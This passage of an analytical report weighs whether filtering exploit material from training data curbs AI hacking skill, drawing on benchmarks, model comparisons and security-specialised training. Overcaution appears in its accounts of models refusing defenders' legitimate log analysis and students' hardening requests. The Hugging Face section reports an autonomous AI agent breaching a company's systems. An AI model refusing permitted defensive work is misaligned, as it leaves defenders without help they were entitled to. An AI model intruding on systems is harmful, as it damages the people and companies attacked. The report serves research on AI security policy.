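A developer filtering training data cannot check who will later use the skills a model learns from a proof-of-concept exploit. The exploit's author may have good intentions, but they do not determine what the model's users will do. Davidson reported the React2Shell flaw responsibly before publishing the exploit, and an attacker could have run the same code. Anthropic's rule for high-risk dual use therefore cannot be applied to training data. The developer has to make one decision for penetration testers, students and criminals together.

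Irregular's five scales carry over better, because the experts who developed them had already set intentions aside. A filter could score a document by how much of an attack it supplies, so a program that only crashes Papercrane would score lower than one that takes over the server. It could also weigh the harm the attack would do and how much defenders would gain from the document. The frequency scale would need a substitute, perhaps an estimate of how many defenders read such documents.

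ATT&CK labels would be a poor basis for filtering. Linder and colleagues compare two requests that fall under the same ATT&CK technique. Both ask for a way to make software start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. Experts rated the Windows request as low-risk, simple and quite common, since ordinary programs start this way all the time, and the Cisco request as riskier, expert-level and uncommon. A filter that deleted everything matching the technique would remove a good deal of ordinary Windows administration.

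The scales also have weaknesses that matter more for a filter than for a refusal policy. Linder and colleagues relied on human experts and leave open how to assign the ratings automatically, which a filter would have to do for billions of documents. The experts sometimes disagreed, for instance over how much experience it takes to extract data from a particular Windows file. They also rated each request on its own, and Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get around this by splitting an attack into harmless-looking pieces. A model is trained on all the pieces, so removing the one document that puts them together may not achieve much if the model can combine the rest.

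A company can relax a model's refusals about an exploit once most people have installed the patch, but a decision to filter training data lasts for the life of the model. However, a model cannot learn in pretraining about a flaw that nobody has yet disclosed. In December 2025, when React2Shell exploits were most dangerous, models could get them only by looking them up. Once those exploits enter a training corpus, they are useful to attackers mainly for learning technique, and penetration testers can learn the same techniques from them.

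### Defenders who needed a capable model

In July 2026 an intruder broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent carried out the attack through many thousands of small actions over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the attack. The investigators then wanted a model to reconstruct the agent's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events.

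The defenders first tried leading commercial models, which blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. With the model's help, they took hours instead of the usual days to establish the sequence of events, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

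The attacker was an OpenAI model, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported a few days later. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that had refused to help as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, the refusals were errors by Anthropic's own standards, because Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign uses of Fable 5.

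Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called afterwards for every defender to have broad access to AI. The company's own account is more measured, describing the experience as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident. That advice depends on good open-weight models continuing to have knowledge of attacks, as GLM-5.2 clearly did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two outside evaluations found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities.

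It is harder to judge whether a filtered GLM-5.2 could have done the same work. The attack commands were in the log, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use information in the prompt. An investigator could also have supplied reference pages on each technique. But a log records the traces of an attack without explaining them, and the investigator may not know which pages to supply until someone has recognised the technique. Telling a decoy from real damage also requires some idea of what the intruder was trying to do. A filter would probably have made the work slower and less reliable without preventing it.

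Refusals also obstruct more routine defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made to language models while defending live systems in an American competition. The models refused or deflected 12.2 per cent of them, including 34.3 per cent of requests about malware analysis and 43.8 per cent of those about making systems harder to attack. The rate was 30.5 per cent for requests that included a word such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent for the rest. The models refused students who said they were authorised more often than those who did not, and they refused half of the requests that contained both an alarming word and a claim of authorisation.

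These models date from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3), so the exact rates are out of date, but the pattern of errors is still relevant to filtering. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. A classifier given only the presence of alarming words or a claim of authorisation did little better than chance, while one that used the overall meaning of the request did well. The models seem to have learned to treat a broad range of requests with related meanings as dangerous, including many for defensive work. A filter's classifier could easily learn to do the same and delete the text from which a model would learn that work. The students could reword a refused request, but rewording would not help if the model had never learned the material.

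When a developer has restricted a model but not filtered its training data, verifying defenders solves part of the problem. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security practitioner recounts that Claude refused a request and that Anthropic approved them for dual-use work a few days after they registered. Anthropic now aims to decide on ordinary defenders within two days and on penetration testers within two weeks, though decisions on testers currently take longer. Even two days would have been too slow for Hugging Face, which needed its analysis within hours.

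### Material that mostly helps attackers

The argument that defenders need attack knowledge is much weaker for some kinds of material. Anthropic explains its prohibited category by saying that these capabilities offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. Ransomware is the clearest example. Linder and colleagues' experts judged that legitimate users almost never need a script that encrypts a Windows system folder. Malware analysts have to recognise such programs, but they can learn to do so from published analyses and rarely work from the source code. They would therefore lose little if a filter removed ransomware source code and kept the analyses.

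Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise some of what is in the prohibited category, including evading security software, which penetration testers do to find out whether that software works. But this affects few people. Most defenders spend their time on updates, configuration, alerts and code review, and Anthropic tells customers that they need no special access for everyday secure development. A general-purpose model that knew little about building exploits could still serve most defenders well if the filter kept the material on vulnerabilities and repairs.

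The specialists could then have a separate model, trained on the full data and available only to people whose identity the developer has checked. This might serve penetration testers better than today's compromise of a single model that has attack knowledge but sometimes refuses to help them. Irregular's argument about expertise also supports this, since expert-level knowledge is harder to find elsewhere and the few people who need it mostly work for known organisations that can prove who they are.

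The arrangement would suit planned work better than emergencies. A company that had not applied in advance would face the same wait as before, and if the developer hosted the model, investigators would have to send the developer their logs, including any stolen credentials. Z.ai tried something in between with a later model, GLM-5.3. It gave selected security partners early access and delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai argued that defenders need open models too, and reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

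## Does skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities come from general coding ability?

Filtering offensive cybersecurity content deprives defenders of useful knowledge, so it is worth doing only if attackers lose more. Attackers would lose very little if a model could work out attacks from its knowledge of ordinary programming. The evidence suggests that models find vulnerabilities largely this way. Exploiting a vulnerability depends more on specialised technique and practice, and a developer can supply the practice in post-training, whatever the pretraining data contained.

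### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Someone could find the Papercrane flaw without knowing anything about attacks. They would read the code that copies a document's title into memory, notice that it assumes titles are short, and look for a line that checks the length. If there were none, they would open a document with a very long title and see what happened. A programmer tracking down a bug does much the same in reverse, starting from the crash and looking for the wrong assumption.

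The flaws that AI models now find can be much subtler, but the reasoning is similar. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Part of the network code keeps track of which data the other computer has received. When that computer reported a range of data, the code checked where the range ended but not where it began, which was usually harmless. The same code would crash the machine if two conditions held at once, which seemed impossible because one number would have to be both too low and too high. Mythos Preview worked out that a range starting extremely far from the real data would make the arithmetic overflow, so that both conditions came out true. To find this, it had to trace values through the code and check whether a seemingly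 impossible case could happen, as a good programmer does when debugging.

Exploitation requires more. To take over the Papercrane server, an attacker has to know what the program stores next to the title, control exactly what the extra characters overwrite, and get around the system's defences. One common defence puts the program's code in a different place in memory each time it starts, so the attacker doesn't know where to find it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading source code is not enough, because the attacker has to reason about the running program's memory and individual processor instructions. Ordinary programmers rarely have to think at this level. People who do usually learn it from exploit write-ups, hacking competitions and the code of earlier exploits, and a cyber filter would remove this material.

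### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks cover different parts of the path from a flaw to an attack. In each, the model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands, look at the results and try again.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can locate a flaw from a description and write a proof of concept. It covers 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, the model receives a description, typically about 24 words long, and the source code from before the fix, typically several hundred thousand lines. The model succeeds if it writes an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one.

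The 2025 results are mixed evidence on the role of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7 per cent of tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0 per cent with extended reasoning. Its knowledge was the same in both cases, so the gain came from thinking longer. But three models tuned to fix ordinary software bugs scored 2 per cent or less. These were small models of 32 billion parameters, so the result shows only that training on software repair does not automatically carry over to these tasks. Scores have since risen above 80 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the benchmark is now close to its practical maximum, partly because some tasks describe the flaw too vaguely to identify it.

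*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests exploitation but not discovery, because it gives the agent a known flaw in V8 and the patch that fixes it. It divides the route to arbitrary code execution into 16 capabilities, and a program checks each one. A model's score is the average share of the 16 that it reaches across 41 flaws, so a model can score 30 per cent without ever completing an attack. V8's sandbox, a defence that confines a webpage's data to one region of memory, stays on.

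The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage, counting the best of three attempts.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 16 |
| Gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Got outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
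| Achieved arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four models could read the patch and reach the faulty code, and even the weakest triggered more than a third of the flaws. The models differ most in the lower rows. Lee and Brumley do not think more time would have closed the gap, because the weaker models often stopped making progress well before they used up their 300 turns.

ExploitGym is the broadest of the three, with 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. It begins roughly where CyberGym ends: the agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs code with unauthorised privileges, which the agent proves by retrieving a secret. With a two-hour limit and the standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. When Wang and colleagues repeated the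 successful attempts with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

These scores also depend on how persistent a model is. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved only seven tasks, because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable. In a longer test, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits after more than two hours. Staying on track through long work helps with any large programming job, and it seems to account for part of the difference between the models.

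### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues describe these skills as a by-product of making the model better at programming, reasoning and working on its own, and write that the same improvements made it better at fixing vulnerabilities.

Their main evidence is a comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine that Mozilla fixed in the next version. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got close another 29 times. These are counts of successful attempts, not of separate flaws. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox and some of its other defences, so the exploits would not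 have been enough to take over a user's computer.

Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by feeding it random input. It grades the worst crash that the model can cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. In a single run on each of about 7,000 starting points, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 crashes at levels 1 and 2, only one at level 3, and none at level 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 at levels 1 and 2, a little more than twice as many as either earlier model, along with a handful at levels 3 and 4 and ten at level 5, all in fully patched software.

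Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. UK AISI also found a step up in its own tests, in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported in May 2026 was 262 per cent above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to 100 million dollars of free use to organisations that searched for flaws with Mythos Preview. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used several AI tools, and the lead maintainer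 saw no sign that the new model was better. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the security company AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. If so, the ability to spot flaws is already widespread, even among models that can do little to exploit them.

### What zero-days prove

A model that reproduces a published exploit may be remembering it. Carlini and colleagues saw this with some older Linux flaws, where Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore rely mainly on zero-days, which are flaws nobody has reported. The training data probably included the source code of the affected programs, but it could not have included descriptions of these flaws, so the model must have worked them out.

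The same argument applies to some of the exploits. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a server, with no human help after the first request. Another test by Anthropic used 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. All of the attacks took place after the models' training data ended. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that only Mythos Preview exploited all the contracts. CyberGym provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in four models' success rates on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff.

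All this rules out memory of a particular flaw, but the model could still have learned the general technique from its training data. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the methods Mythos Preview used were already well understood, even where the flaws and the way it combined them were new. The FreeBSD exploit, for instance, used return-oriented programming, an established method of building an attack from fragments of code already in the target. They add that most human experts also reuse known methods.

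Lee and Brumley looked for memorised exploits in ExploitBench and found the same pattern. Their grader rearranges memory between rounds, so copied exploits with fixed addresses fail, and it rejected 429 such submissions. In the more reliable successes, the agents read the patch, identified which of the program's assumptions had failed, and applied techniques for gaining control that they knew from their training data, as a human expert would.

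Mythos Preview may have gone beyond public knowledge at least once. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee had privately discussed a way to exploit a V8 flaw with the developer of an earlier exploit, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out, though nothing had been published about it. A single case does not show how often this happens, and the individual steps may still have been familiar.

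### The case for targeted training

Another explanation for the jump is that Anthropic trained the model on security tasks in post-training. Large jumps in a single skill usually come from targeted practice, while larger pretraining runs tend to improve everything moderately. Hacking is also very well suited to reinforcement learning. Open-source software provides a nearly unlimited supply of practice targets, checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and Anthropic already had practice environments for coding. On this view, general coding skill lets the model succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes more frequent.

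This is conjecture. Outsiders do not know which tasks Mythos Preview practised on, and Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train for these abilities. That does not rule out incidental training, since a large collection of coding tasks could include security exercises even if nobody set out to produce a skilled attacker. Lee and Brumley's work at least supports the claim that training on such exercises is feasible. They discuss ExploitBench as a possible training environment as well as a test, and argue that its automatic checks give a cleaner reward than a language model's judgment would.

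If skill at exploiting vulnerabilities comes from practice on security tasks, a developer could leave those tasks out of the training data. But if the skill follows from better coding and reasoning, the developer could prevent it only by making the model worse at programming.

### GLM-5.3: the same base model with more training

Comparing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 comes close to a controlled experiment, because both were post-trained from the same base model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, therefore attributes every gain to post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, with two hours per task, it solved 105 tasks, against 29. GLM-5.2 was already fairly capable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

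Pretraining cannot explain a difference between two models that share it. But GLM-5.3 also became a much better programmer, with its score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rising from 46.2 to 66.9, so its improvement in hacking could still be a by-product of coding practice. Z.ai's model card gives some support to this explanation, as it lists "Emergent Cyber Capability" among the gains and reports that it developed faster than the company expected as post-training grew. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments, without separating coding from security.

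Including Moonshot's Kimi K3 makes the comparison more informative because it scores about as well as GLM-5.3 on some coding tests. The table's figures come from Z.ai's model card. The ExploitGym rows show the number of tasks solved out of 869, and the other rows show percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on the command line) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
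| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 |
| ExploitGym, two hours per task | 29 | 105 | 36 |
| ExploitGym, six hours per task | 39 | 130 | 70 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are nearly level on the first two tests and fairly close on CyberGym, but far apart on the exploitation tests. This suggests that skill at exploitation depends on more than coding ability.

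Part of the ExploitGym gap comes from the way Z.ai measured time, which it adjusted for each model's usual speed, assuming 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore produce about as much text in two hours as Kimi K3 could in six. At roughly equal amounts of text, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 70, a smaller but still clear difference. This problem does not affect ExploitBench, which limits turns instead of time.

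Practice on security tasks is the most natural explanation for the remaining difference, but the two models also have different pretraining data, and Moonshot's may have contained less about exploits. The models may also differ in general coding ability despite their equal scores on two coding tests.

If the argument about targeted training is right, developers could bring existing open models to the level of Mythos Preview within about a year. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 solved two-thirds as many ExploitGym tasks as Mythos Preview had, although the two tests had different time limits and numbers of tasks.

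### Kimi K3 and the distillation hypothesis

Z.ai's figure for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench agrees with the 32 per cent that UK AISI and CAISI measured in July 2026. The leading American models scored about 76 per cent in the same assessment. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. In coding, however, Kimi K3 was close to the best American models. In Z.ai's table, it scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, compared with 69.7 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 72.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

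The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, and they tested the American models with the safeguards around them disabled. UK AISI planned to run its standard set of tasks once the weights were public.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, as an explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block most requests for advanced attacks, so Fable's answers would cover programming and general knowledge but contain few exploits. Kimi K3 could then have learned to code like Fable without learning to attack. This would be an accidental cyber filter on the data for later training.

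The evidence for this is thin. The Decoder bases the claim on an accusation and a pattern of scores, and has no information about what Moonshot trained on. It also says the American models revealed their full abilities only after the institutes had disabled the safeguards. That shows that outputs demonstrating those abilities were hard to obtain, but not that Moonshot trained on the outputs available with safeguards on. The scores would look the same if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on its own coding tasks and never given it security exercises.

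Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes the broader claim that distilled models are always inferior and cites GLM-5.1's hacking skills as a counterexample. But GLM-5.1 solved only four ExploitGym tasks while Opus 4.6 solved 15, so the example doesn't settle whether distilled models are inferior at developing exploits.

If The Decoder is right, the case is more informative about post-training than about pretraining. Kimi K3's pretraining data presumably included the usual public write-ups and exploit code, yet the model could not complete a single V8 exploit. Pretraining on such material would then not be enough to teach a model to write exploits.

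### What a pretraining filter could reach

A pretraining filter is unlikely to remove a model's ability to find security flaws. This ability relies on reading code, questioning its assumptions and testing guesses, which a model learns from ordinary software and bug reports. Trying to remove these skills would make the model worse at coding. The filter could remove descriptions of past flaws, but models also find flaws that nobody has described.

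A filter could more plausibly remove material on exploitation techniques, such as how to turn a small memory error into control over memory or how to escape a particular sandbox. Models can learn these techniques from specialised documents, and the agents in ExploitBench seem to have drawn on such documents. In WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser, the route from one common type of flaw to control of memory is short and well documented, and several public models completed the early stages of exploitation. They made no progress on flaws in V8's compilers, which require reasoning about how several stages of processing interact. Mythos Preview succeeded with both. Lee and Brumley attribute the difference to the reasoning involved, but it may also mean that weaker models depend more on documentation, in which case a filter would hinder them more than the strongest models.

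Filtering only the pretraining data cannot control what a model learns from practice. When an agent tests an exploit and sees it fail, it learns something about the target's memory without reading it anywhere. A developer who filtered the pretraining data and then trained the model on security exercises would probably teach it much of what the filter had removed.

Outsiders can also give an open-weight model this practice. An attacker on the *Deep Ignorance* models would need scarce expert data, but here outsiders can use public programs with known flaws and have a computer check the results. Lee and Brumley have published the ExploitBench environments, although an attacker would still need the computing power to train a large model on them. A filtered model might learn more slowly from such practice because it would have to discover techniques that an unfiltered model already knows.

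Developers could measure how much of this skill comes from general coding ability by training two models of the same size, one of them on data without exploit write-ups and exploit code, and giving both the same post-training. If the filter worked, both models should trigger about the same number of flaws on ExploitBench, but the filtered model should do worse at the later steps, starting with turning a flaw into control of memory.

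## What do models trained on extra security data gain?

Companies that build AI models for defenders often take an existing model and train it further on the kind of text that a cyber filter would remove, which is in effect the reverse of filtering. If adding billions of tokens of such text changes little, removing it may change little too. These models usually gain three to five percentage points on tests of security knowledge. There is much less evidence about attack tasks, and most of it concerns models trained on practice tasks rather than on more text. The comparison with filtering is also weak, because every one of these models started from a general model that had already been trained on a lot of security text.

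### Continued pretraining

The usual method is continued pretraining, in which developers train an already pretrained model to predict the next token in text from a single field. This takes far less compute than training from scratch. The main risk is forgetting, because the new training changes the same parameters that store what the model learned earlier. Developers limit forgetting by mixing in general text, and they check for it with tests such as MMLU. The model also tends to get worse at following instructions, so developers normally fine-tune it afterward.

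### Foundation-Sec-8B

Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B in April 2025. Kassianik and colleagues built it by continuing the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, on 5.1 billion tokens of security text. Their crawler had collected 4 tebibytes of raw files, which text extraction, a relevance classifier and other filters reduced to about 0.6 per cent of that size. The team also repeated good documents about attackers' methods in the training data.

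The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four security tests, with two larger general models for comparison.

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 62.3 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| CTI-Bench, matching flaws to types | 63.0 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| CyberMetric | 84.8 | 84.8 | 91.8 | 88.9 |
| SecBench | 73.5 | 72.3 | 83.2 | 80.0 |

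CTI-Bench covers threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and the flaws they use. In its matching test, the model reads a CVE entry and picks the type of weakness from CWE, a standard catalogue with more than 900 categories. For the Papercrane flaw, it would have to recognise that the program writes outside its allotted memory and give the right catalogue number. Foundation-Sec-8B matched a Llama model almost nine times its size on this test. The extra training brought no gain on CyberMetric and SecBench, which cover security more broadly, although larger models' higher scores show that improvement was possible. The score on MMLU fell from 61.7 to 59.3.

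### Primus

Yu and colleagues at Trend Micro took Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B and trained it further on their seed collection and the 2.57 billion tokens they had extracted from FineWeb. They report a 15.88 per cent improvement in a total score over seven security tests. The total adds up six scores between 0 and 1 and subtracts the model's average error on the seventh test, in which the model rates the severity of vulnerabilities on a ten-point scale. That error fell from 1.27 to 1.09 points, which accounts for about half of the improvement. Better matching of flaws to types accounts for another quarter. The six scores other than severity rose by about three percentage points on average. On questions from study material for CISSP, a professional security certificate, the model improved only from 70.7 to 72.3 per cent.

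The model also lost some skill in conversation. After fine-tuning, it scored 7.91 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn dialogue, compared with 8.35 for the original Llama. Yu and colleagues recovered most of the loss by merging the two models' parameters.

### RedSage and MiST

RedSage, published in January 2026, started from a stronger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, which had been pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. Suryanto and colleagues added 11.7 billion tokens of web text, mostly about security, and then up to 0.85 billion tokens from hand-picked sources such as ATT&CK pages, penetration-testing write-ups, hacking tutorials and tool manuals. The average score on nine existing security tests rose from 80.8 to 84.6 per cent. Four-fifths of that gain came from two tests built on CVE entries, the CTI-Bench matching test and a true-or-false test of statements about the entries.

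Suryanto and colleagues also wrote 30,000 multiple-choice questions from their hand-picked sources, a third of them on offensive skills. Qwen3-8B-Base answered 88.2 per cent of the offensive questions correctly before any extra training. RedSage, the version trained further on those sources, answered 88.7 per cent correctly. Qwen3-8B-Base had evidently learned most of this material already, or could work out the answers from the options.

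In *MiST* (2026), Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues at the company Dream started with only 64.7 million tokens, mainly CVE entries, threat reports, detection rules and other reference material. A language model rewrote these documents as textbook chapters, paraphrases, short questions with answers, and explanations of severity ratings, which produced about 0.94 billion tokens. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on this material took just over two hours on eight graphics processors. After fine-tuning, the model averaged 62.4 per cent on 13 security tests, compared with 57.6 per cent for the same base model given only the fine-tuning.

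This 4.8-point gain is the cleanest of the four results because only one stage of training differs between the two models. To keep the tests out of the training data, Ovadia and colleagues removed CVE entries that appeared in two of the CTI-Bench tests and deleted any training example that shared 13 consecutive words with a test. This matters in security because test writers and model builders draw on the same public catalogues.

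The tests differ from project to project, so the gains below are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Text added (tokens) | Average gain on security questions | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 5.1 billion | 2.9 points, four tests | MMLU down 2.4 points |
| Primus | 2.8 billion | 3.1 points, six tests | Conversation worse, then mostly restored |
| RedSage | About 12.5 billion, some of it general | 3.8 points, nine tests | Down 1.6 points, six tests |
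| MiST-8B | 0.94 billion, rewritten from 0.065 billion | 4.8 points, thirteen tests | Slightly better than Alibaba's own fine-tuned Qwen3-8B |

### Whether the lead over larger models lasted

Foundation-Sec-8B led general models of its size only very briefly. Cisco had compared it with Llama models that were nine months old, and Alibaba released Qwen3-8B in the same month that Foundation-Sec-8B came out. When Suryanto and colleagues tested the base versions of both, Qwen3-8B averaged 80.8 per cent and Foundation-Sec-8B 76.9. Qwen3-8B was ahead on seven of the nine tests, and Foundation-Sec-8B led by 12 and 9 points on the other two, which were built on CVE entries.

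RedSage did better against its contemporaries. After fine-tuning, it averaged 81.3 per cent, one point behind Qwen3-32B, a general model four times its size, and five points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then five months old. GPT-5 beat it on every test except the one on matching flaws to types.

MiST's 8-billion-parameter version slightly outscored GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that averaged 61.2 per cent on the same tests, and beat a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters by about four points. But Ovadia and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in all the models, which probably lowered the larger models' scores the most, and they did not test the full-sized GPT-5.4.

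Specialised small models are still better than general models at matching flaws and attack techniques to the right catalogue entries. This helps a security team that has to run its model on its own machines, but an attacker gains very little from knowing a flaw's CWE number. General models have caught up in broader security knowledge by training on more data of every kind.

### Answering questions and carrying out tasks

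PrimeVul, one of MiST's tests, is somewhat closer to practical work. The model sees a vulnerable function and its repaired version separately, and succeeds only if it classifies both correctly. The extra training stage raised MiST's score from 2.9 to 14.0 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so even the improved model did worse than chance, probably because it tends to give two nearly identical functions the same answer. Ovadia and colleagues did not test whether their models could use tools or complete long tasks, and they caution against treating the scores as measures of operational ability.

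Microsoft released a security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, in July 2026 and has published its task results. The model has 137 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion at a time. Microsoft fine-tuned it from a coding model, adding the security training in post-training rather than continued pretraining. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) lists practice in scanning code for flaws, writing proofs of concept and repairing the flaws, with reinforcement learning on real software.

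MAI-Cyber-1-Flash works inside MDASH, a Microsoft system in which more than 100 agents, running on several models, look for flaws and fix them. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that MDASH's score on CyberGym rose from 88.4 to 95.95 per cent when the new model replaced 80 per cent of its models. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still handles the hardest tenth of the tasks. It also explains that the higher score counts any crash, even one caused by a different flaw from the one in the task. The score is 90.4 per cent when a crash has to come from a known flaw in the benchmark, and 86.3 per cent when the system may submit only one attempt. Microsoft does not give the earlier system's score under these stricter rules, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

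On its own, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored 31.4 per cent on CVEBench, a test of exploiting web applications, and zero on all three parts of ExploitGym. The contrast with its CyberGym score fits the idea that exploitation is a separate skill, which practice in finding and repairing flaws does not automatically teach. But Microsoft also trained the model to refuse offensive tasks before testing it, so refusals may explain some of the zeros. Microsoft gives no scores for the coding model it started from, so readers cannot tell how much the security practice added.

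Smaller teams also train on recorded attempts at tasks. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on just 486 successful runs by stronger open models at hacking-competition challenges. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), by a team of seven, post-trained open-weight models on 164,269 runs, about five-sixths of which came from security and hardware environments. Post-training for the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which improved sharply at exploitation, also included practice on security tasks. None of these developers separated the effect of practice from the effect of reading about security.

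Training on security text may still make later reinforcement learning more effective. Ovadia and colleagues gave MiST and the original Qwen3-8B the same reinforcement learning on three tasks, such as predicting a flaw's type from its CVE entry. MiST was more accurate throughout and changed less during the training. A model never trained on security text might therefore need more reinforcement learning to reach the same skill. However, these tasks involved labelling flaws, and the effect may differ for exploits.

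### Adding text is not the reverse of removing it

The first problem with the inference is that the extra text was a small addition. If security text made up the same share of Qwen3's pretraining data as in published measurements of web data, 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, its 36 trillion tokens included 36 to 180 billion tokens of it. RedSage's 12.5 billion tokens would have increased that amount by about 7 to 35 per cent, whereas a good filter would cut it by 90 per cent or more.

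People and models usually learn more from the first document on a subject than from the thousandth. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's score rises by *d* points each time the amount of security text doubles. Adding 35 per cent more text raises the score by log₂(1.35) × *d*, or 0.43*d*. Removing 90 per cent lowers it by log₂(10) × *d*, or 3.3*d*. On this curve, RedSage's gain of 3.75 points would correspond to a loss of about 29 points from filtering out 90 per cent of the text. The true curve is unknown, but as long as it flattens, removing text lowers the score by more than adding the same amount raises it.

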